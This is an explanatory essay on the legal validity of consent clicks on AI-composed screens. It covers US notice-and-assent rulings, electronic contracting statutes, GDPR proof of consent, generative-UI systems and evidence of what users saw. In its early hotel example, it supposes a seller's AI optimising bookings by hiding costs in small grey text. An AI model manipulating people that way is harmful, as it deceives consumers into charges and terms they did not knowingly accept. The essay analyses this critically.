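# The validity of consent given on screens composed by AI

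## What consent screens do and how an AI comes to write them

A consent screen is any display on which a business or a piece of software requests a person's agreement. Checkout pages, cookie banners and sign-up forms are consent screens, and so is a chat message that ends with a question and a button. For most of the web's history, designers laid these screens out in advance, and visitors all saw much the same page. Since late 2025, Google and others have released tools that let an AI write the page at the moment of the request. A generated screen is a consent screen whose wording, layout or both come from an AI in this way. The deployer is the business that uses the AI to deal with people, whether or not it built the system.

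A click on an AI-generated screen can count as consent. Courts and regulators generally look at what the user saw and did, not at who wrote the screen, so AI authorship does not by itself invalidate consent. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions, and that the effect on the consumer's choice matters more than the novelty of the technology. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) similarly argues from European contract law that an AI has no legal personality, so the one who consents is always a person, and the existing grounds for undoing consent (mistake, fraud, duress) still apply. American courts test online contracts by notice and assent, neither of which depends on who wrote the screen.

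But each of these tests is harder to pass, and passing is harder to prove, when an AI writes the screen. If a hotel sets an AI to raise bookings, the AI may settle on a layout that does so by hiding the cost, even though nobody at the hotel chose to hide it. The Competition and Markets Authority warns of a similar risk, that of more manipulative design where agents optimise for "conversion", the trade's word for turning visitors into buyers. Proof is harder because a hotel whose system composes a new page for each guest may have no copy to show in a dispute, whereas a hotel that serves everyone the same page can print it out.

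### A room for $360

A hypothetical hotel has an AI assistant on its website. When a guest asks for a room, the assistant offers one at $400, or at $360 with a membership that is free for 30 days and then costs $14.99 a month. The booking includes an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a request to share the guest's travel history with the hotel's partners. The assistant then composes a screen with "Book for $360?" above a large "Yes" button and everything else in small grey text.

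Everything in the large type is true. The guest does pay $360 that day, $40 less than the other price. But the membership costs $14.99 a month after the free month, and the third charge brings the total to $44.97, more than the guest saved. If the guest pays eleven charges, roughly the number left in the first year after the free month, the membership costs $164.89, and the guest ends up $124.89 worse off than someone who took the room at $400.

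It's hard to say what this guest agreed to, and part of the reason is that the "Yes" button is doing several jobs.

### Four things one click can do

The click may accept contract terms, which here are the terms of the room booking, the terms of the membership and the arbitration clause. It may authorise charges, here $360 now and $14.99 every month until somebody cancels. It may permit a use of personal data, such as passing the travel history to partners. It may also approve an action by a software agent. This approval is minor in the basic example, where the hotel's own assistant only needs permission to place the booking and open the membership. It matters much more when a shopping agent sent by the guest asks for approval. A shopping agent is software that finds, selects or buys things on a consumer's instructions.

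Each of these has its own test. For contract terms, American courts ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms and whether the click showed agreement to them. For a recurring charge, the test under subscription rules is how plainly the seller disclosed the price and the renewal. Permission to use data depends on whether the person knowingly agreed to that use, and not only to the purchase. In Rida's account of European law, an agent's action binds the user only within the authority the user gave it, unless the user made it look as though the agent had more. The law firm Linklaters, surveying purchases by AI agents, likewise treats authority to contract, payment rules and data privacy as separate problems, each with open questions.

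So one click can be valid consent for one purpose and not for another, and a lawyer has to assess each purpose separately. The hotel's case is strongest for the room, because the guest asked for a room, saw "$360" in large type and pressed "Yes". Its case for the membership is much weaker, because the question above the button never mentioned one. Its case for the arbitration clause depends on whether small grey text gave enough notice. Its case for the data request is probably the weakest, because a person who answers a question about the price of a room has not obviously answered one about travel history.

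Engineers who build payment systems for AI agents make a similar separation for their own reasons. In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of open rules that lets an agent handle a purchase inside a chat. Its extension for signed approvals requires two proofs, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the terms of the sale and protects the business, while the payment mandate covers the authorisation to pay and protects the money. The underlying standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), ties the payment to one checkout with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the checkout data. If anyone changes the data, the fingerprint no longer matches, so nobody can reuse an approval for one basket on another.

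That protects against a swapped basket, but much less against the hotel's grey text. The fingerprint covers the checkout data but not how it is displayed, so a guest could see the same data as a clear table of costs or as "Book for $360?". Neither mandate gives permission to share travel history.

### How the screen gets written

The guest types a request, and the deployer's software passes it to the model together with standing instructions and any live information the task needs, such as room rates. The model returns output, which other software turns into a display. How much of the display the model determines varies greatly.

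A fixed template with filled fields is at the cautious end of the range. People write the wording and design the layout in advance, and the system inserts values such as a name, a date or an amount. *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a draft standard published by W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web, works this way. It lets a shop call up a confirmation step during payment and produces cryptographic evidence that the user confirmed the transaction details. Biometric Update reported in 2023 that the browser provides the dialog box. The shop, and any AI working for it, can therefore supply a wrong amount but can't make the amount hard to read by printing it in pale grey.

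OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 so that its AI agents could pay for things. Its approval step is similarly regular. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), users review the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approve it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

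A template protects only the information it has fields for, though. If the hotel booking goes through a template with fields for items, total and card, the screen will correctly show a total of $360, but it will leave out the $14.99 unless somebody built a field for later charges. The AI's authorship also depends on what fills each field. It has almost none when a price comes from a database, but if a model completes a "summary of offer" field in its own words, the display is a generated screen, however rigid the rest of the template is.

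In the middle, the AI chooses among approved components. Google's A2UI is a published standard for this. It began as version 0.8 in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Google launches generative UI standard for AI agents* covers the later version 0.9. It works like this:

1. The application that will show the screen keeps a catalog of parts its developers trust, such as a card, a button or a text field.
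2. The AI sends a message that lists the parts it wants, how they fit together and what data goes in them. The message contains no executable code, and the AI can request only parts from the catalog.
3. The application draws the parts in its own style.

Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) illustrates the idea with a restaurant booking. Instead of a slow exchange about days and times, the AI builds a small form with a date picker, a time selector and a submit button.

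Google designed the catalog mainly for security, to stop an AI from putting harmful code on a user's screen. Approving the parts in the catalog does not mean approving the message an AI builds from them. The AI can label a button "Yes" or "Start membership and book", and it can put the monthly price in the heading or in the last line. The application controls the style, which matters when the AI and the application belong to different companies, a case A2UI was built to handle. A hotel's AI might send the membership terms as ordinary text and another company's app might display them in small grey type, so neither company would have composed the whole screen that the guest saw.

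Free composition is at the far end, where the model writes the text and the layout together. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Google put into its Gemini app, as an experiment called dynamic view, and into AI Mode, the conversational side of Google Search. The model gets tools such as web search and image generation, and detailed instructions on planning and formatting. It writes the code for a complete web page, post-processors fix common faults, and the page goes to the user's browser. At launch, generating a page could take a minute or more, and the team acknowledged occasional inaccuracies.

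In Google's tests, human raters ranked pages by human experts first and AI-generated pages close behind, with every other format far below. The research paper *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) reports an overwhelming preference for the generated pages over the usual formatted text when speed is ignored. These ratings don't measure whether a reader would notice a renewal term, and Google's launch examples were things like probability lessons and a Van Gogh gallery, not checkouts. The two uses are converging, however. *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (The Hotel Blueprint, 2026), a trade chronicle, dates Google's conversion of AI Mode into a booking channel to August 2026. The same product can now generate pages and take bookings, though this doesn't mean the model freely composes the final booking step.

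*Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Runway that generates an interface directly as images instead of code, frame by frame, in response to what the user does. Such a system would have no page source to save, only the images.

Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* classifies these methods slightly differently. It leaves out the filled template and splits the middle ground in two, depending on whether the AI picks whole hand-built components or sends a structured description of the elements to display. It describes the same trade-off throughout, with more freedom for the AI meaning less control for the business.

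The trouble for consent begins with designers' limited control over the screens AI composes. *GUIDE* (2026), a research paper on tools for designers, starts from the problem that designers "cannot directly specify or see every interface" a generative system may produce. It proposes a scoring model that learns a designer's intentions from the designer's edits. In a study, 12 practitioners preferred the resulting screens to those of a strong baseline. That helps a brand keep its look, but a good average score is a weak defence when someone who was shown a bad screen disputes their consent.

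The ordinary advice on testing has a similar gap. Developers usually compare a new page with a stored picture of how it should look, but Google Cloud points out that this can easily fail when the page changes with each request. It recommends testing whether the working parts, such as a specific button, are present and respond, regardless of their exact placement. The hotel's screen would pass this test because the "Yes" button works and the membership terms are there. But the test doesn't check placement, size or colour, which a court or regulator would want to know about.

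### Whom the AI works for

The same words can come from AIs in different positions. In the hotel example, the AI works for the seller. Marriott's conversational search tool is a real example of this. *Marriott Begins Rollout of AI Trip Planner on Site and App* (O'Neill, 2026) reported its rollout in June. The tool is on the company's own site and app and helps travellers choose from more than 10,000 of its hotels. A seller's AI is not neutral about whether the guest takes the membership, and a sensible guest will read its offers with that in mind.

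An AI may instead work for a platform between the two sides. Booking.com, which sells rooms in other companies' hotels, has an agent named Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, September 2026). A platform has its own commercial interests and may also control the screen on which a hotel's terms appear.

Often the platform's AI handles only the conversation. When Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT in July 2026, both sent travellers to the hotel company's own website to complete the reservation, according to Constantin (2026), *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*. The final consent screen then belongs to the hotel. The guest may still arrive there with a belief about the price formed in the chat, so the chat is sometimes worth examining too.

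An AI can also work for the user. A faithful shopping agent that met the hotel's offer would work out the $164.89 and show it to the guest before asking for approval. OpenAI's agents with ChatGPT Wallet are a current example. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. ChatGPT also hosts sellers' apps, so whether an AI works for the buyer or the seller can depend on its task as well as on the company that runs it. OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases. If it began to, it would earn money from sales in which its software acts for the buyer.

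For now, a person usually still clicks to approve a purchase made by an AI agent. Visa told Fortune (2026) that it expects most agent purchases at first to involve a notification asking the consumer to approve the purchase itself. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A user who sets such limits approves purchases before any screen has shown what they are.

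## Testing notice and agreement under American contract law

When a person still clicks, American courts use a two-part test to decide whether the click accepted the seller's terms. The terms bind the user only if the screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something, such as pressing a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously showed assent.

In most of the cases, a customer sues, the company answers that its linked terms contain an arbitration clause, and a judge has to decide whether the customer accepted those terms. The company has to prove that an agreement exists. It could do so by showing that the customer actually knew about the terms, but it rarely has that evidence. It usually relies instead on inquiry notice, which is notice clear enough that a reasonable person would have known there were terms to read, whether or not they read them. Federal courts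 apply state contract law to this question, most often California's, and have mostly treated other states' rules as nearly the same.

The underlying idea appears in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that predates the web. Conduct counts as assent only if the person intends the conduct and has reason to know that the other side may take it as agreement. A hotel guest can therefore accept terms without reading them, but pressing a button isn't acceptance if a reasonable guest would have thought the button did something else.

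Judges sort screens by how the user supposedly accepts the terms. A browsewrap links the terms somewhere on the site and treats use of the site as acceptance, and courts seldom enforce it. A clickwrap requires the user to accept the terms separately, usually by ticking a box, and courts routinely enforce it. A scrollwrap also makes the user scroll through the terms first. A sign-in wrap treats signing up, continuing or buying as acceptance of linked terms. It falls between a browsewrap and a clickwrap, and most of the hard cases concern this type. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the taxonomy "trash" because judges end up asking about notice and assent anyway. The categories still predict results fairly well, at least for screens with a box to tick.

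### From Netscape to Ticketmaster

In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002), visitors to Netscape's website pressed a "Download" button to get free software. They would have had to scroll further down the page to find any mention of a licence. The Second Circuit held that the visitors had no reasonable notice of the licence and had not assented to it.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller's website linked to its terms at the foot of each page, and on some checkout pages the link was close to the button. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against Barnes & Noble. It held that a link near a button is not enough by itself, and that the site also had to tell users that using it meant agreeing to the terms.

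In *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), a passenger entered card details on a phone and pressed "Register". A line on the same screen began "By creating an Uber account, you agree" and went on to name the terms in capitals, as a blue underlined link. The Second Circuit found that the passenger and Uber had formed a contract. The button read "Register" rather than "Create an account", but nobody treated the difference as a problem at the time.

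The Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) concerned websites that offered gift cards and free samples in return for personal details. Each had a large green "Continue" button below the words "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", which were in tiny grey type. The link to the terms was underlined but the same grey. The judges found the type barely legible and held that underlining is often not enough to show an ordinary user where a link is. The pages also failed the second part of the test, because nothing on them connected pressing the button with agreeing. The court suggested fixing this with a sentence such as "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions".

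Ticketmaster and Live Nation used a very similar sentence in the Ninth Circuit case *Oberstein v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2023). Customers saw it when they created an account, signed in and bought a ticket, each time next to the button and with "Terms of Use" in bright blue. They had also gone through a full registration, which suggests a continuing relationship and so gives a reasonable person some reason to expect terms. The court enforced the terms but warned that this sort of screen "invites second-guessing" and that "clickwrap is the safest choice".

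### Three screens at ClassPass

The warning proved accurate two years later, in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025). ClassPass sells packages of visits to gyms and fitness studios. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a plan for $39 the first month and $79 a month afterwards. She signed up through a landing page that did not mention the company's terms and three screens that did. ClassPass stopped charging her when gyms closed in March, then resumed about a year later, and she sued. A divided panel held that she had never accepted the terms.

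The first screen had a field for an email address, followed by a "Continue" button, the word "or", and an equally large button for signing up with Facebook. A grey sentence with blue links appeared below these, in the smallest type on the page. It was well worded, stating that clicking either button meant agreeing to the terms. But a person who had just typed an email address would press "Continue" and have no reason to read past the Facebook option. The judges found the notice outside the user's "natural flow" and its type "timid in both size and color", so notice was inadequate and the click could not count as assent.

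On the second screen, which asked for a name, ClassPass put the sentence "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" directly above the button, a much better place. But the button was labelled "Continue", so a user couldn't be sure whether typing a name and continuing was signing up or just a step towards it. Because of that doubt, the majority held that continuing did not show agreement to the terms.

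The third screen was the checkout page. Below the card fields, it showed a question about gift cards, then small text about the $79 renewal with the words "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy", and last a button labeled "Redeem now". Nothing connected the button to the agreement. Because of the gift card question, a user might have thought that "redeem" referred to a gift card.

ClassPass argued that the three screens together were enough. The majority replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". A user has to assent to terms after getting notice of them, so a click on the first screen can't accept terms when the notice appears on the second.

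The judges also considered how long the customer would have expected the relationship to last. Someone who opens an account expects rules, and so has more reason to look for fine print than someone who makes a single purchase or starts a free trial. ClassPass invited people to "join" and spoke of a "membership", but it also promised "no commitments" and never asked for a username or password. The majority counted this factor for neither side, which hurt ClassPass because it had the burden of proof.

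Judge Bybee dissented. He counted 107 words on the first screen, 18 of them in the notice, and found it hard to believe that a reasonable user would miss the notice. He also noted that in *Patrick v. Running Warehouse* (2024) the same court had enforced terms where the notice referred to "submitting" an order and the button read "Place Order". He argued in effect that Chabolla must have understood she was signing up, since by the third screen she had given her email address, name and card number.

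That is a fair question about the purchase, but the majority was asking about the terms. A person can know that a button buys a membership without knowing that it also accepts a separate document containing an arbitration clause. ClassPass asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the law had never required "magic words", according to Crowell & Moring's *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements*. The Ninth Circuit was still citing the panel's ruling as authority in August 2026.

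### Different pages for different customers

JustAnswer's customers paid between $1 and $5 to put a question to an expert. Under the company's terms, that payment also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Several sued, and because the company had changed its payment page over time, they had not all seen the same one. The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) therefore comes closer than the other cases here to the situation a generated screen creates. The judges went through the pages customer by customer:

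- Tasha Davis saw small grey text on a grey background, some of it hard to read, and not directly above or below the "Start my trial" button. The notice was not conspicuous.
- Kristie Nelson saw a later version with the colour problem fixed. The text was still small and still not next to the button, so this notice failed too.
- Kseniya Godun, Latoya Foust and Moya McDowell saw a box beside an "I agree" statement, and JustAnswer had already ticked it. They only had to press "Connect now". The court didn't decide whether they had adequate notice, because nothing explained that pressing the button meant agreeing.

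JustAnswer also relied on a landing page that Godun had seen. The white text there was close to the button, but it looked unrelated to the transaction because it was on a black border outside the main frame. The company also could not rely on the text messages and emails it sent after sign-up, because they came too late and did not look like contract documents.

The box was pre-ticked, and it was not clear that customers could untick it. The court noted that it might have decided differently if customers had had to tick the box themselves, because that would have made the form a clickwrap.

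The court also clarified that context, such as whether the customer is starting a long relationship, can help satisfy only the first part of the test, so a business can't use it to make up for a missing explanation of what the click means. A button's label has to match the notice, so even a well-chosen label can't replace the notice in a sign-in wrap. The court stressed that there is no checklist for the look of the page. Font size, colour, contrast, placement and clutter all count, but none of them decides the case alone.

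### Judge Nelson's objection

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the majority opinion in *Godun* and a separate concurrence criticising the precedents he had applied. On the first part of the test, he objected that courts keep turning remarks about particular pages into rules, and he warned judges not to "freeze the internet in judicial amber". His main example was the suggestion in *Berman* that underlining is often insufficient. He argued that people have recognised underlined links since the early web, and he would have found the notice to Godun, Foust and McDowell conspicuous.

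He went further on the second part, writing that the Ninth Circuit "got it wrong" and the Second Circuit "got it right". The Ninth Circuit requires an explicit statement that a particular act will count as agreement, which in his view comes very close to demanding magic words. Traditional contract law has no such requirement. It gives people's words and conduct their reasonable meaning and lets a court infer agreement from the circumstances, as the Second Circuit did in *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023) when it accepted a notice that began "I agree" without any "By clicking" clause.

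The majority bases its case for the rule largely on *Berman*, where the court observed that clicking a button does not by itself signify agreement to anything. This seems to me the better answer for web pages.

Clicking "Continue" usually means only that another page is coming, so it lacks the settled meaning of a signature at the foot of a paper contract. The rule is also easy to follow, since one sentence satisfies it, and even Judge Nelson, who objected to it, acknowledged that a bright line has benefits. His objection is stronger where the context leaves no real doubt, because the rule then lets a customer who understood the deal escape it because of how the screen was worded.

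The explicit-statement rule is probably the easier part of the test for a deployer, because software can check whether a notice names the button beside it. Checking whether a reasonable person would have noticed the notice is much harder.

### How later courts have applied the test

An imperfect screen can still pass after the two 2025 rulings. In the Ninth Circuit's *Massel v. Successfulmatch.com* (2025), a dating site's links were neither blue nor in capitals, and the trial judge had refused to enforce the terms mainly for that reason. The appeals court reversed. The page was uncluttered, and it instructed users to review the agreements and tick an "Agree" box or go without access. ClassPass's links had failed on a busier page even though they were blue. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reads the ruling as confirming that text must tie the "I agree" box to the sign-up button.

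A tick box also helped a credit union win in the Ninth Circuit's *Ortiz v. University Credit Union* (2025). The customer had to tick a box beside the bold words "Member Agreement" and then press "Agree". Some of the surrounding text was small and grey, and the button was a few lines away. The judges thought neither mattered, because the grey words were redundant and having to tick the box was likely to draw the customer's eye to the agreement.

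Without a tick box, results are harder to predict. *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, decided by a federal trial judge in California in April 2026, involved the same company as *Chabolla* and three screens much like the ones in that case, but this time ClassPass won. On one screen the notice referred to signing up with Facebook while the button read "Continue with Facebook", but the judge relied on a bold "Sign up" heading. Another notice referred to "the button" when there were two, and the judge read this to mean either. Goldman, in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, compares the field to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He notes that the ruling never cites *Godun* and that the judge cited no evidence about what consumers think.

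The two ClassPass rulings conflict slightly less than they appear to, because one checkout screen in *Blackburn* stated that clicking "Redeem now" meant agreeing, and Chabolla's checkout screen had no such statement. Still, a lawyer who had read only the earlier case, *Chabolla*, would have had good reason to expect ClassPass to lose again.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit returned to close scrutiny in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026). The purchase page of SimpliSafe, which sells home security equipment, had two columns, each with a "Place order" button and a notice. The judges focused on the left-hand button because customers filled in their details on that side and the company had no evidence that the two plaintiffs had used the other button. The left-hand notice was in small grey type, with a wide gap between it and the button. Just above the notice, SimpliSafe had used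 larger navy italics to warn customers that the site would save their card details, so it evidently knew how to make text stand out but had not done so for its terms.

The company also pointed to forms that the plaintiffs completed when they started a trial of its alarm-monitoring service. Two of these failed as well. They presented the terms as part of a consent to receive messages, and they stated that "submitting this number" meant agreeing, though the button below read "Next". But one plaintiff, Travis Schlueter-Beckner, had seen another form that both sides accepted as binding, so the court sent his claims to arbitration. It found no agreement to arbitrate with the other plaintiff, Zach Babka.

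*Massel*, *Ortiz* and the SimpliSafe ruling are unpublished, so they do not bind later panels. Their number is a sign of how unsettled the subject is. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, counted three such rulings on online terms within ten days. Other appeals courts add to the variety. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) compares *Chabolla* and *Godun* with the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* from the same spring.

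### When the screen changes every time

A business that shows every user the same page can use earlier rulings on that page. Ticketmaster benefited in *Oberstein*, where the court noted that several earlier courts had already accepted the same websites. If a judge rejects the page, the business can fix it once for everyone. A business that generates a screen for each user has neither advantage, because a ruling on one user's screen settles little about the next user's.

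If the hotel's assistant composes 10,000 booking screens a month and 98 percent of them would satisfy a court, 200 guests a month would not be bound by the terms, and the hotel would not know which ones. In a dispute, the hotel would also first have to prove what that particular guest saw.

The most common failing in these cases is a mismatch between the wording of the notice and the label on the button, and an AI could easily produce one. Good prose varies its words, so a model might well write "By reserving, you agree to our terms" above a button labelled "Continue". Most readers would find that natural, but under *Chabolla* it may mean there is no contract, while under *Blackburn* it may not matter. A human designer makes the mistake once, and someone may catch it in review, but a model that composes the screen anew for each display could make it every time.

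Courts look at the pages of a transaction together. In the SimpliSafe case, the judges thought the preceding "Shipping" page had made users more inclined to click the left-hand button. If an assistant moves the button or the notice between steps, a guest may look where the last notice was and miss the new one. A mention of terms ten messages earlier in a chat may be part of the context, but the guest still needs adequate notice when agreeing and an explanation of which act counts as agreement.

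Courts put the burden on website owners partly because, as the judges explained in *Berman*, owners have complete control over the design of their sites. The argument for putting the burden on the business seems at least as strong when a deployer lets a model compose the screen, even if the deployer pleads that it never chose the layout. The deployer has less control in practice, but it gave that control up by choice, and the guest never had any.

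### What the electronic contracting statutes add

Two statutes establish that a contract is not invalid merely because software took part in it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, some with changes. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Under both, a contract or signature does not lose its legal effect just because it is electronic.

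UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. This definition covers an AI that composes and runs a booking screen. Under Section 14, a contract can form between two such programs, even if nobody looked at what they did, or between a program and a person. To contract with a program, a person need only take a step they are free to refuse, with reason to know that it will make the program complete the deal. E-SIGN also protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

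So neither the guest nor the hotel can escape the booking just because no human at the hotel saw the offer. But the statutes do not relax the two-part test. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, and its phrase "reason to know" is close to the Restatement's standard for assent.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A business can prove this in any manner, for instance by showing that its login procedure is reliable. That helps the hotel if a guest denies having pressed "Yes", but the meaning of "Yes" still depends on the context and surrounding circumstances.

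Section 10 gives individuals a limited right to undo a mistake. Say a guest means to book one night but types 11, and the assistant books immediately. The guest can avoid the booking if the assistant gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The guest must also notify the hotel promptly on learning of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have used or benefited from it. The hotel can't remove this right in its terms. The right doesn't arise if the hotel shows a review step with a way to go back, though the ordinary law on mistake would still apply.

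A changing layout makes such slips more likely. If "Yes" and "No thanks" swap positions between displays, a guest who taps from habit may well press the wrong one. Section 10 less clearly helps a guest who pressed the intended button but misunderstood the offer, for example by taking $360 to be the whole cost. That guest would have a stronger argument that they lacked adequate notice of the membership terms.

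### The hotel's screen, one change at a time

Suppose the hotel's "Book for $360?" screen has a large "Yes" button and, some way below it at the foot of the message, small grey text that includes "I agree to the terms" with a grey underlined link. The room booking itself is probably valid, but it is unclear whether the guest also accepted the linked terms, including the arbitration clause.

The hotel probably loses on the first part of the test. The text is small, pale and away from the button, much as in *Berman*. The context doesn't help the hotel much. A person booking one room has little reason to expect a continuing relationship, and the large type does not mention the membership that would create one. On the second part, "Yes" answers a question about a room at $360, and nothing explains that it also accepts terms.

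The table shows the original screen with one feature changed at a time. The results are predictions of how a court that follows the Ninth Circuit would rule.

| Change | Conspicuous notice? | Unambiguous assent? | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey text turns black | Probably not; still small and distant | No | *Godun*, Kristie Nelson's page |
| Text moves directly above "Yes" | Arguable | No | *Chabolla*, second screen |
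| Link turns blue | Probably not | No | *Chabolla*, first screen |
| Text reads "By pressing Yes, you agree to the terms" | Probably not | Only if the notice is adequate | *Chabolla*, first screen |
| Guest must first open an account | Somewhat stronger, probably not enough | No | *SimpliSafe*, purchase page |
| Guest must tick a clearly labelled "I agree to the terms" box above "Yes" | Probably | Probably | *Ortiz* |
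| The same box, already ticked | Arguable | No | *Godun*, pre-ticked pages |

Only the box that the guest has to tick is likely to satisfy both parts by itself. Without it, the hotel needs several changes together: readable text placed right beside the button, a link that looks like a link, and a sentence that names the button. A court that followed the Second Circuit might not require that sentence, but it would still require a notice that a reasonable guest would see.

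A much smaller change can undo a good screen. Suppose the hotel makes all of those changes, so that "By pressing Yes, you agree to the terms" appears in clear type just above the button, but the assistant then relabels the button from "Yes" to "Reserve my room" because that sounds friendlier. The notice now refers to a button that isn't there, and the hotel again needs a judge who reads the screen as generously as the one in *Blackburn* did. Even if it finds one, the guest could still challenge the terms on other grounds, such as misrepresentation or unconscionability.

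## Proving which screen the user saw

The predictions in the hotel table assume that a court knows what the guest's screen looked like. If the guest and the hotel disagree about that, the hotel has to prove it, both in American contract cases and under European data law.

### Who carries the burden

An American company that relies on a contract only has to prove that the contract more likely than not exists. But the question usually comes up early in a lawsuit, when the judge gives the customer the benefit of reasonable doubts. The Northern District of California applied this rule against Target in *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (2025). A gap in the company's evidence therefore hurts its case, even if the customer remembers nothing about the screen.

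Article 7(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expressly requires an organisation that relies on a person's consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same rule.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020). Orange România, a mobile phone company, kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that the customer knew about this and agreed, and its sales agents ticked a box beside that statement before the customer signed. The company said the agents had asked customers aloud and ticked the box only if they agreed. Romania's data regulator fined the company anyway and ordered it to destroy the copies.

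The court held that neither the ticked box nor the signature proved consent by itself. The organisation must show that the customer had clear information about how it would use the data and then actively agreed. The judges left it to the Romanian court to find out what had happened in the shops.

An entry reading "data sharing: yes" in the hotel's database would be much like Orange's ticked box. It may be accurate, but it doesn't show who or what set it, or what the guest had read by then, so the hotel also needs a record of the screen.

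### Companies with the wrong pictures

When the pandemic stopped events, customers sued the online ticket seller Eventbrite over refunds. The company argued that they had accepted its arbitration clause by signing up or buying tickets. In *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2020), Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California counted six different notices in use at any one time, because the desktop site, the mobile site and the phone app each had its own sign-up and purchase pages. The plaintiffs had opened accounts from January 2018 onwards and bought their tickets from December 2019 onwards, but Eventbrite's pictures of the pages were mostly from January 2016 and from the time of the lawsuit. The company said the look had changed only slightly.

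The pictures had other faults. One, which Eventbrite said a customer saw in August 2019, included a "Continue with Apple" button that the company later said it had not shown anyone until April 2020. Others showed only part of the checkout page, with the notice directly above "Place Order". According to the plaintiffs, that button stayed fixed at the bottom of the window while the rest of the page scrolled, so a buyer could press it without reaching the notice. The judge refused to order arbitration.

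Eventbrite tried again with better evidence and won eleven months later, in *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2021). Its director of engineering stated under oath which page existed when one of the plaintiffs placed her orders, and explained the basis for that knowledge. The company also conceded that some of its earlier pictures were not what the plaintiffs would have seen, and the judge called its conduct "troubling". He thought a company could easily avoid the problem by saving an image of its page whenever it changes the design.

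Target's evidence in *Dawson* had a similar problem with dates. The company argued that a customer had accepted its terms when he opened an account in 2014, but the sign-up screen it produced dated only from October 2022. It also relied on a sign-in screen that he might never have seen, because customers could choose to stay signed in. A Target witness stated that the checkout screen looked the same on any device. The customer then produced a screenshot from his iPhone, in which the terms were out of sight unless he scrolled to the bottom, which he didn't need to do to buy anything. The judge relied on the screenshot and called this fact critical.

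In *Rushing v. Williams-Sonoma, Inc.* (2025), Judge Orrick had already certified a class of Californians who had bought bedding from the company, whose brands include Pottery Barn and West Elm. Williams-Sonoma asked him to remove the customers who had accepted its arbitration clause. As evidence, it offered a few desktop screenshots from three periods, some from one brand and some from another, but none from a phone. A witness whose team ran the online checkout stated that the checkout process was the same across websites and apps. The judge said that her statement proved nothing about how the pages looked.

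The same witness acknowledged that "minor visual elements" might have changed over the years. One example was a bright Visa button next to the other checkout buttons, which can draw a customer's eye away from a notice. The sign-up page for a rewards programme had clearly changed since 2019, but the company produced no witness who knew the designs in between, and the class was not narrowed.

PayPal got much of its evidence from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Twelve named plaintiffs had sued over Honey, PayPal's coupon-finding browser extension, and in February 2026 the judge went through them by the year they signed up. Goldman, in *If You Don’t Keep Good Records, Don’t Be Surprised*, describes the results:

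- For 2015, PayPal submitted no picture at all.
- For 2019, it had only the page for signing up by email, which apparently none of the plaintiffs had used.
- For 2020, it had a picture of a tick box beside the terms, but no evidence that users had to tick it. PayPal called that "self-evident". The judge declined to assume it, partly because the box below, for marketing emails, was probably optional.
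- For 2021 and 2022, the archived page contained no mention of terms.

PayPal failed to get arbitration for ten of the twelve. The 2016 to 2018 notice failed because it was small and faint, so missing evidence doesn't explain all ten. But PayPal could have avoided losing on the tick box. A still picture can't show how a page behaves, and Goldman recommends saving video as well.

A cropped screenshot can hurt the company that submits it. Goldman's *Another TOS Formation Fails* covers a case in which Big Little Feelings submitted only an excerpt of its screen. The plaintiff offered fuller screenshots, including one that showed the button but not the notice, and the company lost.

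### Who was looking at the screen

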